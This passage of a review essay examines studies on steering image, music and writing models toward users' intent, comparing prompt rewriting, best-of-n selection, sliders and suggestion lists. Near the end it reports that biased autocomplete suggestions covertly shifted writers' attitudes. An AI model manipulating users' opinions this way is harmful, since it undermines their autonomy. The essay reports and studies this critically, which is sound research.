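Across 118 goal headlines, raters were very satisfied with about 17% of the results, and the last attempt was closer to the goal than the first only 47% of the time, no better than chance. The ban on words makes this test harder than ordinary writing, where someone who wants the word "progeny" can ask for it. The test is better evidence about conveying a tone or style than about getting specific content.

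### What a blind rewriter can achieve

Vafa and colleagues also compared each participant's first picture with their best one, using DreamSim, a program that scores how similar two pictures are and is meant to match human judgement. The best attempt scored 23% higher than the first on average. Some gain is to be expected, because the best of five pictures can't be worse than the first, and even aimless changes to a prompt will sometimes help.

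To estimate how much aimless changes can achieve, the researchers took 100 of the sessions and gave the language model GPT-4o only the participant's first prompt, without the goal or any picture the participant had generated. They asked it for "more detailed variations", generated a picture from each, and used DreamSim to find the one closest to the goal. If none was closer than the participant's first picture, they counted the gain as zero. This blind method achieved 52% of the participants' average gain with four rewrites, the same number as the participants had, and 87% with twenty.

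After the first prompt, the prompts were rewritten blind, and the goal affected the result only when DreamSim picked the closest picture. This test is the most direct evidence so far for the masking claim, because the image models received no further information about what anyone wanted, yet the kept picture improved by about half as much as it did when people looked at each result and corrected it. An evaluator who saw only the first and the best picture could easily credit that improvement to the system's response to correction.

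The growth from 52% to 87% is also about what would come from simply picking the best of a larger set of pictures. If the similarity scores of the first picture and the blind ones all follow the same bell curve, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 21 is 1.89 above it. Twenty rewrites should then bring about 1.6 times the gain of four, and the reported shares imply a factor of 1.7. On the same assumption, it would take some forty or fifty blind rewrites to match what participants achieved with four revisions, so a revision by someone who could see the goal and the last result was worth roughly ten blind ones.

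The test shows that 52% of the participants' gain was possible without understanding, so an improvement of that size is weak evidence of understanding. It doesn't show that 52% of their gain was luck, because they may have made the same gains by seeing what was wrong. Someone who guesses throughout a true-or-false test gets about half the answers right, but someone with full marks didn't necessarily guess half of them.

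The test also does not isolate resampling in the strict sense of repeating the same request. Every rewrite changed both the wording and the random noise, and the researchers did not rerun the first prompt unchanged for comparison. The instruction to add detail also makes the blind gain harder to interpret. If more detailed prompts generally work better with these models, part of that gain came from better prompting that required no knowledge of the goal. If the details GPT-4o invented tended to lead away from the goal, repeating the original prompt might have done even better.

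### Evidence that people learn from their attempts

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier and larger experiment from December 2023, in which 1,893 people each had ten attempts to copy a target picture. Each participant used DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without their knowledge. Participants saw one picture per prompt, but the researchers later generated ten from each prompt and averaged their similarity to the target. This largely removed the effect of chance, because a poor prompt that happened to yield one good picture gained little from it.

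Prompts still improved with each attempt, by an estimated 0.0011 with DALL-E 2 and 0.0021 with DALL-E 3, on a similarity scale where an identical picture scores 1. Over the nine attempts after the first, that adds up to about 0.010 and 0.019. The average difference between the two models was 0.016, so practice with DALL-E 3 raised scores about as much as upgrading from DALL-E 2 did. Both effects were small compared with the differences between targets, whose average scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.89.

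Jahani and colleagues ran the prompts written for each model on the other to find out why DALL-E 3 did better. Prompts written for DALL-E 2 did better on DALL-E 3, which accounted for 51% of the advantage. The rest came from how people wrote prompts for DALL-E 3, which were 24% longer on average. Those prompts brought no significant benefit on DALL-E 2. People had adjusted to what DALL-E 3 could follow, which they could learn only by using it.

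When GPT-4 silently rewrote users' prompts, DALL-E 3 lost 58% of its advantage. The rewrites often added details or changed the meaning, which hurts when the aim is an exact copy. (GPT-4 also altered many prompts in the condition without deliberate rewriting, but less heavily.) Like the blind rewriter in the later study, GPT-4 didn't know the target, but in this study nobody generated several versions and kept the closest. This makes it more likely that the blind rewriter's gain came from selection rather than from better prompts, although the two studies used different models and targets.

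Jahani and colleagues also found that luck in one picture influences how people steer the next. When a prompt happened to produce a better picture than it usually would, participants tended to keep more of its wording in the next prompt and add to it, and their next picture was better too. When the picture was worse than usual for the prompt, they were more likely to try a different approach. They couldn't tell whether a picture's quality came from the prompt or the random draw. The effect didn't carry over to their overall results.

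The targets in this experiment were photographs and designs from stock-image sites, which DALL-E may have been unable to reproduce. The scores therefore mix the producibility gap with the steerability gap. Vafa and colleagues sampled goals from the model to solve this problem.

*Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025) measured skill in describing a picture separately from skill in choosing one. The study asked 50 professional artists and 49 other people to copy pictures made by the same model they were using. For each picture, participants wrote one prompt of up to 30 words, saw four results from different seeds and picked the best. The artists' prompts produced closer copies, by 0.03 on a similarity scale where their copies typically scored about 0.9. The artists were no better at picking from the four results, but those results were so alike, with an average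 similarity of 0.93, that the choice could make little difference. GPT-4o, shown the picture to copy, wrote prompts that worked about as well as the artists' and better than the other participants'. At least some of the shortfall in copying tasks therefore comes from how ordinary users describe what they see.

Chatbot users had already run into similar difficulties. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) studied people without AI expertise who tried to improve a chatbot by writing instructions for it. Vafa and colleagues write that the participants struggled to make systematic progress. According to a summary of the study on the site Chuniversiteit, writing good prompts takes a lot of trial and error even for experts, and includes testing systematically whether a change to the prompt works. A single conversation can't show whether an instruction works, because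 a good reply may be due to chance.

### Choosing pictures as a way of steering

Vafa and colleagues tried a method that needs words only at the start, since both writing prompts and following them seemed to cause trouble. The user writes one prompt and gets one picture. The system then offers two variations, and the user picks one of them or keeps the current picture. The session ends after four rounds.

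The variations come from changing the random noise that the picture starts from. If $z$ is the noise behind the current picture and $\epsilon$ is fresh noise, the noise behind a variation is

$$z' = \frac{(1-s)\,z + s\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{(1-s)^2 + s^2}}$$

The number $s$ sets how far the variation departs from the current picture, and the denominator keeps the overall strength of the noise constant. At $s = 0.1$, the new noise has a correlation of 0.99 with the old, so the picture should change little. At $s = 0.5$, the correlation is 0.71. At $s = 1$, none of the old noise remains, and the variation is a new draw from the same prompt, as if the user had pressed "generate again".

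Below that extreme, the user's selection also steers the model. In ordinary best-of-n, the user chooses only after the system has drawn all the pictures, so the choice can't affect them. Here each choice determines the noise from which the next two pictures come, which changes what is likely to appear. If the host picks the variation with the boat further left, the next pair will start from that one. Four successive choices among three options can follow 81 different paths, so they can convey more about the goal than a single choice among nine pictures.

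The researchers set $s$ by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to favour options that earn more reward. The program tried ten values of $s$ for each of the four rounds, over 60,000 simulated sessions in which another program played the user and always chose the picture that DreamSim rated closest to the goal. The resulting schedule of four step sizes did not depend on a particular user's goal, so everything specific to that goal still had to come from the user's choices.

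In a study with 500 participants, Vafa and colleagues compared this method with rewriting prompts and with a version of picture steering that had no learned schedule. The goals were general pictures and tile patterns that are hard to describe in words. The table gives the share of sessions in which the last picture was closer to the goal than the first, and the average gain in DreamSim score.

| | General pictures: improved | General pictures: gain | Tile patterns: improved | Tile patterns: gain |
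|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 54.7% | 0.025 | 56.2% | 0.029 |
| Choosing variations, no learning | 62.0% | 0.040 | 66.8% | 0.053 |
| Choosing variations, learned steps | 74.2% | 0.053 | 70.7% | 0.072 |

In the March 2025 preprint of *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, steering with steps learned by reinforcement learning gained more than twice as much as rewriting prompts, while steering without learning gained only 1.6 to 1.8 times as much. The abstract of the version published at NeurIPS later that year still reports a more than twofold improvement, but attributes it to "simple image-based steering mechanisms" and doesn't mention reinforcement learning.

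The comparison with rewriting also favours the picture method in two ways. People choosing variations saw eight new pictures, while people rewriting prompts saw four. They could also keep a picture they liked, whereas rewriting was scored on the fifth picture even if the third was much better.

Plain resampling might have done well by the same standard. A user could draw eight more pictures from the original prompt and keep whichever of the nine was closest to the target. If they judged similarity exactly as DreamSim does, they would improve on the first picture eight times in nine (89%), because each picture is equally likely to be the closest. Real users would do worse, since their judgement differs from DreamSim's, but nobody knows by how much. The study had no group that did this, so it can't show that steering through choices works better than choosing among the same number of pictures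 drawn from the original prompt.

The comparison between the two picture methods is fairer because only the size of the steps differed. Both groups saw the same number of pictures and could stay with any of them. The learned steps did better on every measure, but the differences in the share of improved sessions (12 percentage points for general pictures and 4 for tiles) were less than twice their standard errors. This suggests that step size matters, but the evidence is weaker than the overall twofold gain implies.

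*The Steerability of Generative Models* (Bentley, 2025), an MIT thesis, generalises the approach as Reinforcement Learning for Human Steering. A developer would define a set of possible steering tools, simulate people using them, and keep the settings that bring the simulated users closest to their goals. How well this works depends on how closely the simulation matches real users. In the picture study, DreamSim guided the simulated users during training and also scored the real participants' results, so any quirk in how it measures similarity would favour the learned method. DreamSim's scores and the human ratings in the main study broadly matched on which image models were easier to steer, but they ranked different models first.

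### Assigned goals and newer models

Giving people a picture to copy makes their intent known, but it also makes the task unlike most uses of an image generator. The task is easier because the goal stays on the screen and participants don't have to imagine it. It is also stricter, because a participant in the benchmark loses marks for every difference from one particular picture, while the host would accept many different foxes as long as the layout and colours were right. The 60% dissatisfaction rate therefore can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users fail to get what they want. The goals also came from random captions, and what people ask for in practice may be easier or harder to reach.

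In the study in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, 128 participants worked on their own tasks. The system also lets people steer by choosing pictures, but each choice answers a question about one feature. For example, someone who asks for a hiking club's app icon might choose a mountain, a boot or a backpack as the main element. The system adds the answer to an editable list of requirements, then asks the question expected to reduce its uncertainty most. Participants rated the results 19.8% closer to their intentions than those from writing prompts by hand. These ratings don't measure distance from a known goal, but they suggest that steering by pictures helps with more than copying.

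The age of the models is another limit. The picture-steering experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022, because the researchers needed direct access to the noise and a model small enough to respond within seconds. Current image models follow prompts much better. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) notes that scores on two older tests of prompt-following, GenEval and DPG-Bench, are now so high that small differences are hard to interpret, and that the tests' rankings can differ substantially from people's preferences. A high score therefore doesn't show that users can get the picture they want.

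Seeds can still make a visible difference. *Steering Generative Models for Accessibility* (2026) shows four pictures that Google's Nano Banana Pro made from a single prompt for a pictogram of the New York skyline at night. They differ in background, lettering and perspective. This is only one prompt, but a participant in the copying task would have had to match details like these.

Harder tests also show that current models can make better pictures than they usually do from the original request. *GenOlympiad* (2026) tested GPT-Image-2.5 on requests near the limit of what image models can do. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first, the strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0. The image model did not change, so the gain came from reaching pictures it could already make. Some of the requests involve calculation or symbols, and for these GPT-5.6 Sol may have worked out the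 answer as well as stating more clearly what the user wanted. Another rewriting model, PromptEnhancer-32B, brought almost no overall improvement.

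## Music novices given sliders instead of repeated generation

When users are asked to copy a picture, researchers can measure how close they get. People who make music with AI usually start from a mood or a story instead, so researchers have often just asked them how much control they felt. In *Novice-AI Music Co-Creation via AI-Steering Tools for Deep Generative Models*, Louie, Coenen and colleagues (2020) asked this of beginners who used either steering tools or plain regeneration. In a follow-up study, listeners judged whether the music conveyed what its composers meant.

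### What novices disliked about generating again

The researchers began by interviewing 11 people. Nine had played an instrument for at least five years, but most had no formal composing experience. Each tried an editor in which the user writes a few notes and a model completes the piece in four voices (soprano, alto, tenor and bass). The user can erase any part and have the model fill it in again.

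Participants found the amount of music overwhelming. They could hear that something was wrong but couldn't tell which note was causing it because so many played at once. One asked whether the model could add a single line of harmony instead of four.

The other difficulty was randomness. One participant had written a dark, suspenseful motif, and the model surrounded it with what the participant called "nice music to play at an upscale restaurant". The new notes harmonised with the motif but lost its suspense, and the editor offered no way to ask for it. Generating again meant "rolling dice", and participants wanted an alternative.

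### How the steering tools work

Louie and colleagues then built Cococo, an editor based on Coconet, a model that learned from Bach's four-part chorales. It works on two-bar passages divided into 32 time steps, and chooses among 46 pitches for each voice at each step. Cococo adds these tools:

| Tool | What the user does | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Voice lanes | Marks voices and time steps, such as the bass line of the first bar | The model fills only the marked region |
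| Example slider | Picks a passage and asks for "similar" or "different" notes | Notes from the passage become more or less probable |
| Conventional–surprising slider | Asks for more or less predictable notes | The temperature changes, between 1/8 and 2 |
| Major–minor slider | Asks for happier or sadder music | Notes from a major or minor chord become more probable |
| Multiple alternatives | Listens to several versions, three by default, and keeps one or the original | The user selects from several draws |

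The conventional–surprising slider controls sampling temperature, so it doesn't favour any particular mood. The multiple alternatives feature is best-of-n sampling, with the user choosing the best result.

The example slider and the major–minor slider rely on what Louie and colleagues call a *soft prior*. Coconet gives every pitch a probability, based on the surrounding music. The slider supplies a second set of probabilities, which are high for encouraged notes and lower, but never zero, for discouraged ones. The program multiplies the two and divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

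$$p_{\text{adjusted}}(x)=\frac{p_{\text{model}}(x)\,p_{\text{prior}}(x)}{\sum_y p_{\text{model}}(y)\,p_{\text{prior}}(y)}$$

Suppose the next note can only be E, G or E flat, and the user has moved the slider towards minor. The program first finds the most probable minor chord at that point in the music. If that chord is C minor, it contains G and E flat but not E.

| Note | Model's probability | Preference | Product | Adjusted probability |
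|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.060 | 25% |
| G | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | 56% |
| E flat | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.045 | 19% |

E flat becomes almost twice as likely and E less than half as likely. E is still more likely than E flat, because the model gave it a much higher probability based on the surrounding notes. This keeps the new music compatible with what the user has already written, but it also means a soft prior can do little to bring in a note that the model gives almost no probability.

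Small changes to single notes can have a larger combined effect than selection could. If a passage had eight such notes, each drawn independently, a version with E flat for all eight would become about 150 times as likely, whereas choosing the best of three versions could make it at most three times as likely. Coconet's notes depend on one another, so the real figure would differ.

### The comparison with 21 novices

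Each of the 21 participants composed one piece with Cococo and one with a plain editor, spending 15 minutes on each. The plain editor looked similar and let users select any region and regenerate it, but had none of the steering tools. About half the participants started with each editor. They chose an illustration from the card game Dixit and tried to capture its mood, then rated both editors on scales from 1 to 7. The p-values come from paired t-tests, corrected for 15 comparisons.

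| Rating | Cococo | Plain editor | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| I could express my creative goals | 5.5 | 3.8 | 0.0006 |
| Controllable | 5.9 | 3.5 | < 0.0001 |
| Comprehensible | 5.3 | 3.2 | < 0.0001 |
| Trust in the AI's capability | 6.1 | 4.8 | 0.0008 |
| The composition felt like mine | 5.2 | 3.8 | 0.007 |
| The composition felt complete | 5.0 | 3.7 | 0.012 |
| Effort | 4.1 | 4.8 | 0.15 |
| The composition felt unique | 5.1 | 5.0 | 0.65 |

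Participants rated the AI as less capable when they could only regenerate, although the editors used the same model with different tools. This supports the objection that users notice their own retries and hold them against the system.

Cococo also made mistakes easier to find. Most participants used the voice lanes to build a piece one voice at a time, listening after each addition, so when they heard a dissonance they had a good idea where it came from. One participant described stopping at "checkpoints" before the model generated more. With the plain editor, participants received everything at once and then tried to repair it.

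Generating several alternatives helped participants understand the AI's behavior as well as choose a version. One participant asked for several versions of a single harmony line, found them all poor, and concluded that the existing soprano and bass allowed few better options. This reasoning is sound, because if half of all possible versions had been usable, three in a row would be bad only one time in eight. Another participant set the example slider to its "similar" extreme, got four identical versions, and gradually moved it back to learn what it did. Participants had more trouble telling a limit of the AI from bad luck when they used the plain editor.

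The sliders did not always do what participants wanted. Some used the "surprising" slider to get shorter, busier notes, but it was only loosely related to those qualities. One participant drew the first half of a rising line by hand, hoping the model would continue it. When the results were disappointing, some blamed the notes they had written themselves.

Participants in the Cococo condition had every tool at once, including multiple alternatives, so the study can't separate the effect of control from the effect of choice. Someone who picks from three versions may feel more in control, and end up with a better piece, even if the sliders do nothing. Some participants said that having options made the music feel like theirs, whether or not they used them. Louie and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate the effect of soft priors from the effect of having more controls.

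They also didn't measure the quality of the music. The 5.5 for expressing creative goals is the composers' rating of their own success, and they knew what they had been trying to express.

### Whether listeners heard what composers meant

*Expressive Communication* (Louie, Engel and Huang, 2021) also had listeners judge the music. Twenty-six people composed 15-second piano pieces to convey the picture and three keywords on a card. Twenty listeners then compared pairs of pieces that the same composer had made for the same card, and said which better evoked the feelings the card conveyed.

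This time the baseline was explicitly best-of-n. In the "Radio" interface, composers asked for ten random phrases and picked one. In the steering interface, they built the phrase from three five-second chunks, choosing from ten options for the first and five for each of the others, and could also ask for a lower pitch, a faster tempo or more dissonance.

The program generated a large stock of chunks in advance and met those requests by discarding the ones that didn't fit, whereas a soft prior changes the model's probabilities. So the steering interface was also a form of selection, but a more efficient one. Suppose each chunk has an independent 30% chance of suiting the card. A phrase of three chunks then suits it 2.7% of the time, and ten phrases include a good one 24% of the time. Someone choosing chunk by chunk finds a suitable one at every stage 67% of the time, and hears 100 seconds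 of music instead of 150. Each choice also influences the later chunks, because they continue the earlier ones.

In a second comparison, composers used the Radio interface with two models, Music Transformer and the less capable PerformanceRNN, which tended to produce less coherent music. The table shows how much composers and listeners gained from better steering and from the better model. Listeners answered on a scale from −2 to 2, where 0 means no preference.

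| | Steering instead of picking from ten | Better model, still picking from ten |
|---|---|---|
| Composers' sense of control | +2.42 | +0.32 |
| Composers' sense of ownership | +2.38 | +0.56 |
| Composers' rating of how well the piece expressed the card | +0.42 (not significant) | +0.60 (not significant) |
| Listeners' preference for how well it evoked the card | +0.31 | +0.24 |

The better model produced about three-quarters as much gain with listeners as steering did, but only about an eighth as much gain in composers' sense of control. A composer's sense of control is therefore a poor guide to how well the music conveys its intended meaning. Listeners also heard a difference in expression, while composers reported no clear difference, though with only 26 composers the study could have missed a modest one. Listeners reportedly found the steered pieces more musical too, but the average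 in the paper has a minus sign, which on the paper's own scale would favour the Radio interface.

The benefit of steering depended on the emotion. Steered pieces conveyed the card better for fear and conflict, but for sadness and curiosity they did no better than a phrase picked from ten random ones. Music Transformer tends towards steady, coherent music, so its random phrases often suit a sad card and seldom a frightening one. PerformanceRNN, with its irregular rhythms, was better at fear. Magenta, the Google music project that presents both studies on its blog, says in summary that more steerable interfaces led to more evocative pieces. That is true on average but not for every emotion, and the result for each emotion rests on about five pairs, since 26 pairs were spread over five cards.

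These results fit how best-of-n sampling works. Choosing from ten samples can make up for a lack of control when the model often produces what the composer wants. An audience that hears only the chosen piece then won't hear a difference, though it does when the wanted music is rare. The composers rated the Radio interface only 2.58 for control, even though they rated its music 4.96 for expression.

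The high rating for expression may also help explain the Cococo results. Cococo users felt they could express their goals much better than users of the plain editor, which offered no set of alternatives. When the baseline offered ten phrases, self-rated expression no longer differed significantly. Perhaps having alternatives to choose from accounted for much of the earlier gain, but the two studies also used different models and tasks.

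*VidTune* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. Twelve video creators used VidTune and another soundtrack tool, both of which used the same music model and produced four tracks per prompt. VidTune suggested prompts, varied them to make the four tracks less alike, and gave each track a picture that reflected its sound. The creators made 28 tracks on average with VidTune and 16 with the other tool, whose tracks they often found very similar. They felt more expressive with VidTune (5.58 against 4.50 out of 7), but their satisfaction did not differ significantly, and four still wanted finer control, such as a way to make only the piano louder.

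### Feeling in control of current music tools

Current text-to-music systems produce finished audio from a written description, so beginners have to find the right words. In *Understanding the Potentials and Limitations of Prompt-based Music Generative AI* (Choi, Moon and colleagues, 2025), novices preferred prompts to other kinds of input, but users found it hard to explain how to change a result they didn't want.

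Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Associative Chain*, tested a guide that leads people from a story to a musical prompt. A butterfly, for example, might suggest "delicate" and "agile", which lead to quiet, fast music. They assigned each of 188 people either this guide or a sheet of musical terms. People with the guide reported 0.29 points more control on a seven-point scale. The guide may well have helped them work out what they wanted, but no AI generated any music in the experiment, so their ratings can't show whether a system would have followed their prompts.

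In a second experiment, 60 people listened to the same eight AI-generated excerpts. Half of them also saw an explanation of how each excerpt's features related to its theme, such as a fast tempo representing leaping flames. This group gave the music higher ratings for fitting its theme than the others did. An explanation can evidently make the same music seem closer to an intention, so judgements of whether a piece conveys its meaning are more informative when listeners have only the music.

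Cameron and Blackwell (2026), in *Structural and Representational Agency in LLM-Driven Timbre Generation and Interpolation*, distinguish what users can cause from what they can know about it. They gave 36 instructions, such as "make it brighter", to a sound-design tool they had built and measured the audio before and after. With the stronger of two language models, half of the 18 instructions changed the sound by more than normal measurement noise, nearly always in the right direction. With the weaker one, none did, because the program could not read the model's output, used the current sound as its target, and then reported that it had reached the target. The study did not test how users would react, but someone who trusted that report would wrongly believe they had steered the sound.

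Even when the music matches the request, the request may not be the reason. In *Beyond Prompted Agreement*, Wang (2026) generated music from the same description and seed, with and without a time signature in the prompt. Without one, Stable Audio 3 produced music with four beats to the bar 96.9% of the time, according to automatic beat detection. Adding "4/4 time signature" reduced this to 56.3%. A composer who asked for four beats and got them would naturally credit the instruction, even though it made that result less likely.

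Asking for three beats raised their frequency from 1.6% to 48.4%, so a composer who wants a waltz would need about two draws on average instead of 64. But this depended on the wording. On a smaller set of prompts, "three beats per bar" never produced three beats, while "four beats per bar" produced four beats more often than "4/4" did. With the new wording, the model had stopped distinguishing between the two instructions, but a test that only requested four beats would have made this look like an improvement in control.

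Users may also change what they want. In *AI-Assisted Music Production*, Ronchini, Comanducci and colleagues (2025) watched 17 music producers work with a text-to-music model. Several said the output didn't match what they had in mind, and some then changed their project to suit it. One found a new direction in experimental music this way. A producer who does this can be pleased with the finished track, so satisfaction at the end doesn't show that the system captured the original idea.

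Finished songs also leave out the suggestions that people turned down. During a week of ordinary use reported in *MIDI-LLM* (2025), 58 hobbyist songwriters accepted 594 of the 4,002 suggestions they generated and listened to, or about one in seven. Some of the suggestions came from versions that ignored the users' text controls, so this isn't the success rate of a single system.

Wang, Wang and Cai (2025) counted retries directly in *MusicWeaver*. Their system represents a piece as a readable plan of sections, recurring themes and features such as energy. A user who wants to replace a bridge with a chorus changes that part of the plan, and the system regenerates only the affected bars and a short transition around them. Twenty people revised music either by editing the plan or by typing instructions and regenerating until they were satisfied.

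Editing the plan took 1.8 attempts on average and 97 seconds, compared with 3.4 attempts and 181 seconds for typed instructions. Participants also rated it higher for control (81 against 64 out of 100) and for leaving the rest of the piece alone (83 against 62). The drop in attempts is more concrete evidence of control than the ratings. However, participants decided when a revision was good enough, and no outside listeners compared the revised pieces, so it isn't clear whether the final music was closer to what participants wanted.

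## Writers choosing among suggestions rather than giving instructions

A writer can judge a suggested phrase in seconds, so picking from several takes less time in a text editor than in a music or image tool. In *Choice Over Control*, Dang, Goller and colleagues (2023) let writers both select and steer, and concluded that they preferred choosing from several suggestions to telling the model what they wanted. If people would rather select than steer, many discarded suggestions may reflect how they like to work rather than a failure of the system.

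### Prompts inside and outside the story

Dang and colleagues call a prompt *diegetic* if it is part of the text itself. Someone who writes "Once upon a time, I saw a fox" and asks for a continuation steers the model with words that stay in the story. A *non-diegetic* prompt is an instruction that doesn't appear in the story, such as "Write about the adventures of the fox". The model receives both as text, so they differ in what the writer has to do.

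The 129 participants each wrote five short texts, one without suggestions and one with each of four interfaces, in varying order. They spent about five minutes on each text and chose from a range of story and argument topics, such as the disappearance of the actor Matt Damon. The interfaces offered either one suggestion or a list of three, with or without a box for instructions. Writers pressed Tab to see suggestions, Tab again to replace them, and Enter to accept one. If they left the instruction box empty, the model completed the sentence. The model was a version of GPT-3 designed for editing text.

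### What writers accepted

Participants accepted a suggestion in 74% of sessions with three suggestions and 55% of sessions with one. A session lasted from the first request until the writer accepted or cancelled, so it could include several presses of Tab. With single suggestions, the acceptance rate was 45% without the instruction box and 65% with it. With three suggestions, the box did not raise the rate.

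Offering three suggestions helped about as much as one would expect from best-of-n, where the best of several samples is kept. If each suggestion had an independent 45% chance of being acceptable, a list of three would contain an acceptable one 83% of the time. The actual rate was somewhat lower, perhaps because the suggestions in a list were sometimes alike. An evaluator who compared only acceptance rates could conclude that the interface with the list captured writers' intent better, although both interfaces used the same model.

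The rise in acceptance of single suggestions from 45% to 65% with the instruction box is harder to explain. Participants wrote an instruction in only about a fifth of the requests where they could. At that rate, accepting every suggestion that followed an instruction would have raised acceptance only to about 55%, and they in fact accepted 64% of such suggestions. They may have written instructions much more often with single suggestions than with three, or the box may have affected acceptance in some other way. For example, writers without the box could cancel a suggestion by continuing to type, whereas with the box their typing went into it. The rise therefore does not cleanly measure the effect of instructions.

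In their closing comments, 75 participants preferred several suggestions and 23 preferred one, while 21 favoured instructions and 24 opposed them. Participants wrote open comments about these two separate features and did not have to choose between three suggestions without instructions and one suggestion with them.

The table shows how much each feature multiplied the odds of a higher rating after each task. The figures for suggestions are inverted so that both columns show the effect of adding a feature.

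| Rating | Three suggestions instead of one | Instruction box instead of none |
|---|---|---|
| I felt in control | 1.5 | 1.4 (just short of significance) |
| Distracting | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| I had to edit suggestions by hand | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Writers felt more in control with three suggestions than with one, and the instruction box increased their sense of control by nearly as much. The box also significantly increased their sense that they could influence the text. The two features differed mainly in how distracting writers found them. The longer list halved the odds of a higher distraction rating, while the box doubled them.

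Counting instructions underestimates how much writers steered, because they also steered through the draft itself. When they could see only one suggestion at a time, they put more of their intent into the draft. They wrote about 1.5 more words of a sentence before asking for help, and they asked less often at the start of a sentence, where the story could go anywhere. One participant described steering the story towards topics where good suggestions were likely.

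### Why instructions cost effort

The 397 instructions averaged 2.5 words, and many were just keywords, such as "school" or "friendly". Even these interrupted people, because a writer in the middle of a sentence has to stop thinking about the story, work out what they want from the model, put it into words and then return to the story. Reading a list of suggestions also takes attention, but the writer only has to recognise a good continuation, which is usually easier than coming up with a request.

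Thirty-three participants commented on the difficulty of learning to write instructions, and one found that thinking of an instruction was often as hard as writing the sentence. A rough calculation shows why writers might skip instructions. Suppose a suggestion suits the writer 45% of the time without an instruction and 65% of the time with one. The writer then needs an average of 2.2 suggestions without an instruction and 1.5 with one. If requesting and reading a suggestion takes three seconds, the instruction saves about two seconds, and typing it may well take that long.

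Instructions are more useful when the writer wants something unusual. If only one suggestion in 50 would be acceptable, and an instruction raises that to one in two, the instruction saves more than two minutes. Some of the participants' requests were of this kind, including those for a type of pistol, the name of an alien planet and a place on the Danube.

The burden of writing instructions also depends on the writer and the interface. One participant found it "highly annoying" to shape a sentence until the model produced something relevant, and thought instructions were intuitive. Dang and colleagues also note that writers accepted 64% of the results when the instruction box appeared at the cursor, but only 17.6% in an earlier study where writers typed requests in a sidebar. The studies differed in many ways, but a box that keeps the writer's hands and eyes on the text may well help.

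### Whether the preference holds with newer tools

GPT-3 is several generations old, and its weaknesses may have made instructions less worthwhile. But a stronger model also makes better suggestions without instructions, which reduces the need for them. None of the newer studies discussed here repeats the comparison of one and three suggestions, with and without instructions, so whether the preference still holds is unknown. The studies do suggest that people readily use controls that take little effort.

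*Functional Flexibility in Generative AI Interfaces* (Lehmann and Buschek, 2024) observed ten people editing text by talking to an AI. The participants typed short commands and did not negotiate over the results. A second version offered common commands as toolbar buttons beside a box for free prompts, and its twelve users switched between the buttons and the box. *PromptCanvas* (2025) gave creative writers adjustable widgets for controlling the output and found that the widgets improved their experience.

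In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), writers said they felt in control partly because the suggestions were relevant to what they had typed in an instruction box, and partly because they could reject them. One writer wanted room for more instructions. In its review of earlier research, *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) describes two strategies that keep writers in control. One gives the AI a separate workspace and lets writers decide when to ask for help, and the other presents the AI's text as proposals.

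The effort of writing a prompt can be useful. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) tested interfaces that led people to write longer prompts and found that this could make the resulting text feel more like their own. People clearly liked saving effort in a five-minute task for an online study, but they might choose differently for a text they cared about.

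### What acceptance measures

An acceptance rate measures how often writers accept suggestions, but not what they intended before seeing them. Writers may accept a suggestion because it matches what they had in mind, is good enough, or gives them a different idea.

One participant in *Choice Over Control* typed the instruction "train" and then changed the topic to "zoo". Dang and colleagues don't explain why. The participant may have wanted a day out in the story all along and tried "train" first. They may have settled for a zoo because the suggestions about trains were poor, or something in a suggestion may have made a zoo more appealing. The finished text would be the same in each case.

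There is good evidence that writers often accept suggestions that are merely good enough. For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had just written about the effects of social media with an assistant that completed their sentences. They replayed each session and asked what the writer had been thinking when a suggestion appeared. Most said they accepted suggestions they broadly agreed with, and some accepted anything that didn't contradict them. Without the suggestion, one would probably have given a different reason for the same opinion. Others admired the polished prose. When writers choose this way, a high acceptance rate mainly shows that the suggestions were fluent and inoffensive.

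Acceptance can also understate how well a suggestion fits. Another of the 19 turned down a suggestion they called "fine" because they wanted to put the point in their own words. *Nonslop* (2026) notes that such decisions may also depend on social norms about originality, and that researchers have paid them little attention.

Writers sometimes prefer text they think misrepresents them. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write paragraphs about their political opinions with and without AI. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs were AI-assisted judged the writers of those paragraphs to be more opinionated, competent and socially privileged. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text, even when they knew about the distortions. Reward models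 trained to reduce the distortions also made writers less likely to accept the text. Perhaps the writers wanted both to sound competent and to come across as themselves, and gave up some of one for the other, but a single decision to accept the text can't show that trade-off.

### Suggestions that change what writers think

An assistant can also shift the opinion a writer set out to express. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments with a total of 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes the work in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some received suggestions from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour such tests. Afterwards, their attitudes were nearly half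 a point more favourable to the tests, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote unaided. Reading the AI's arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

According to Dolan, attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggestions. In a log of accepted suggestions, these participants would appear to have ignored the assistant.

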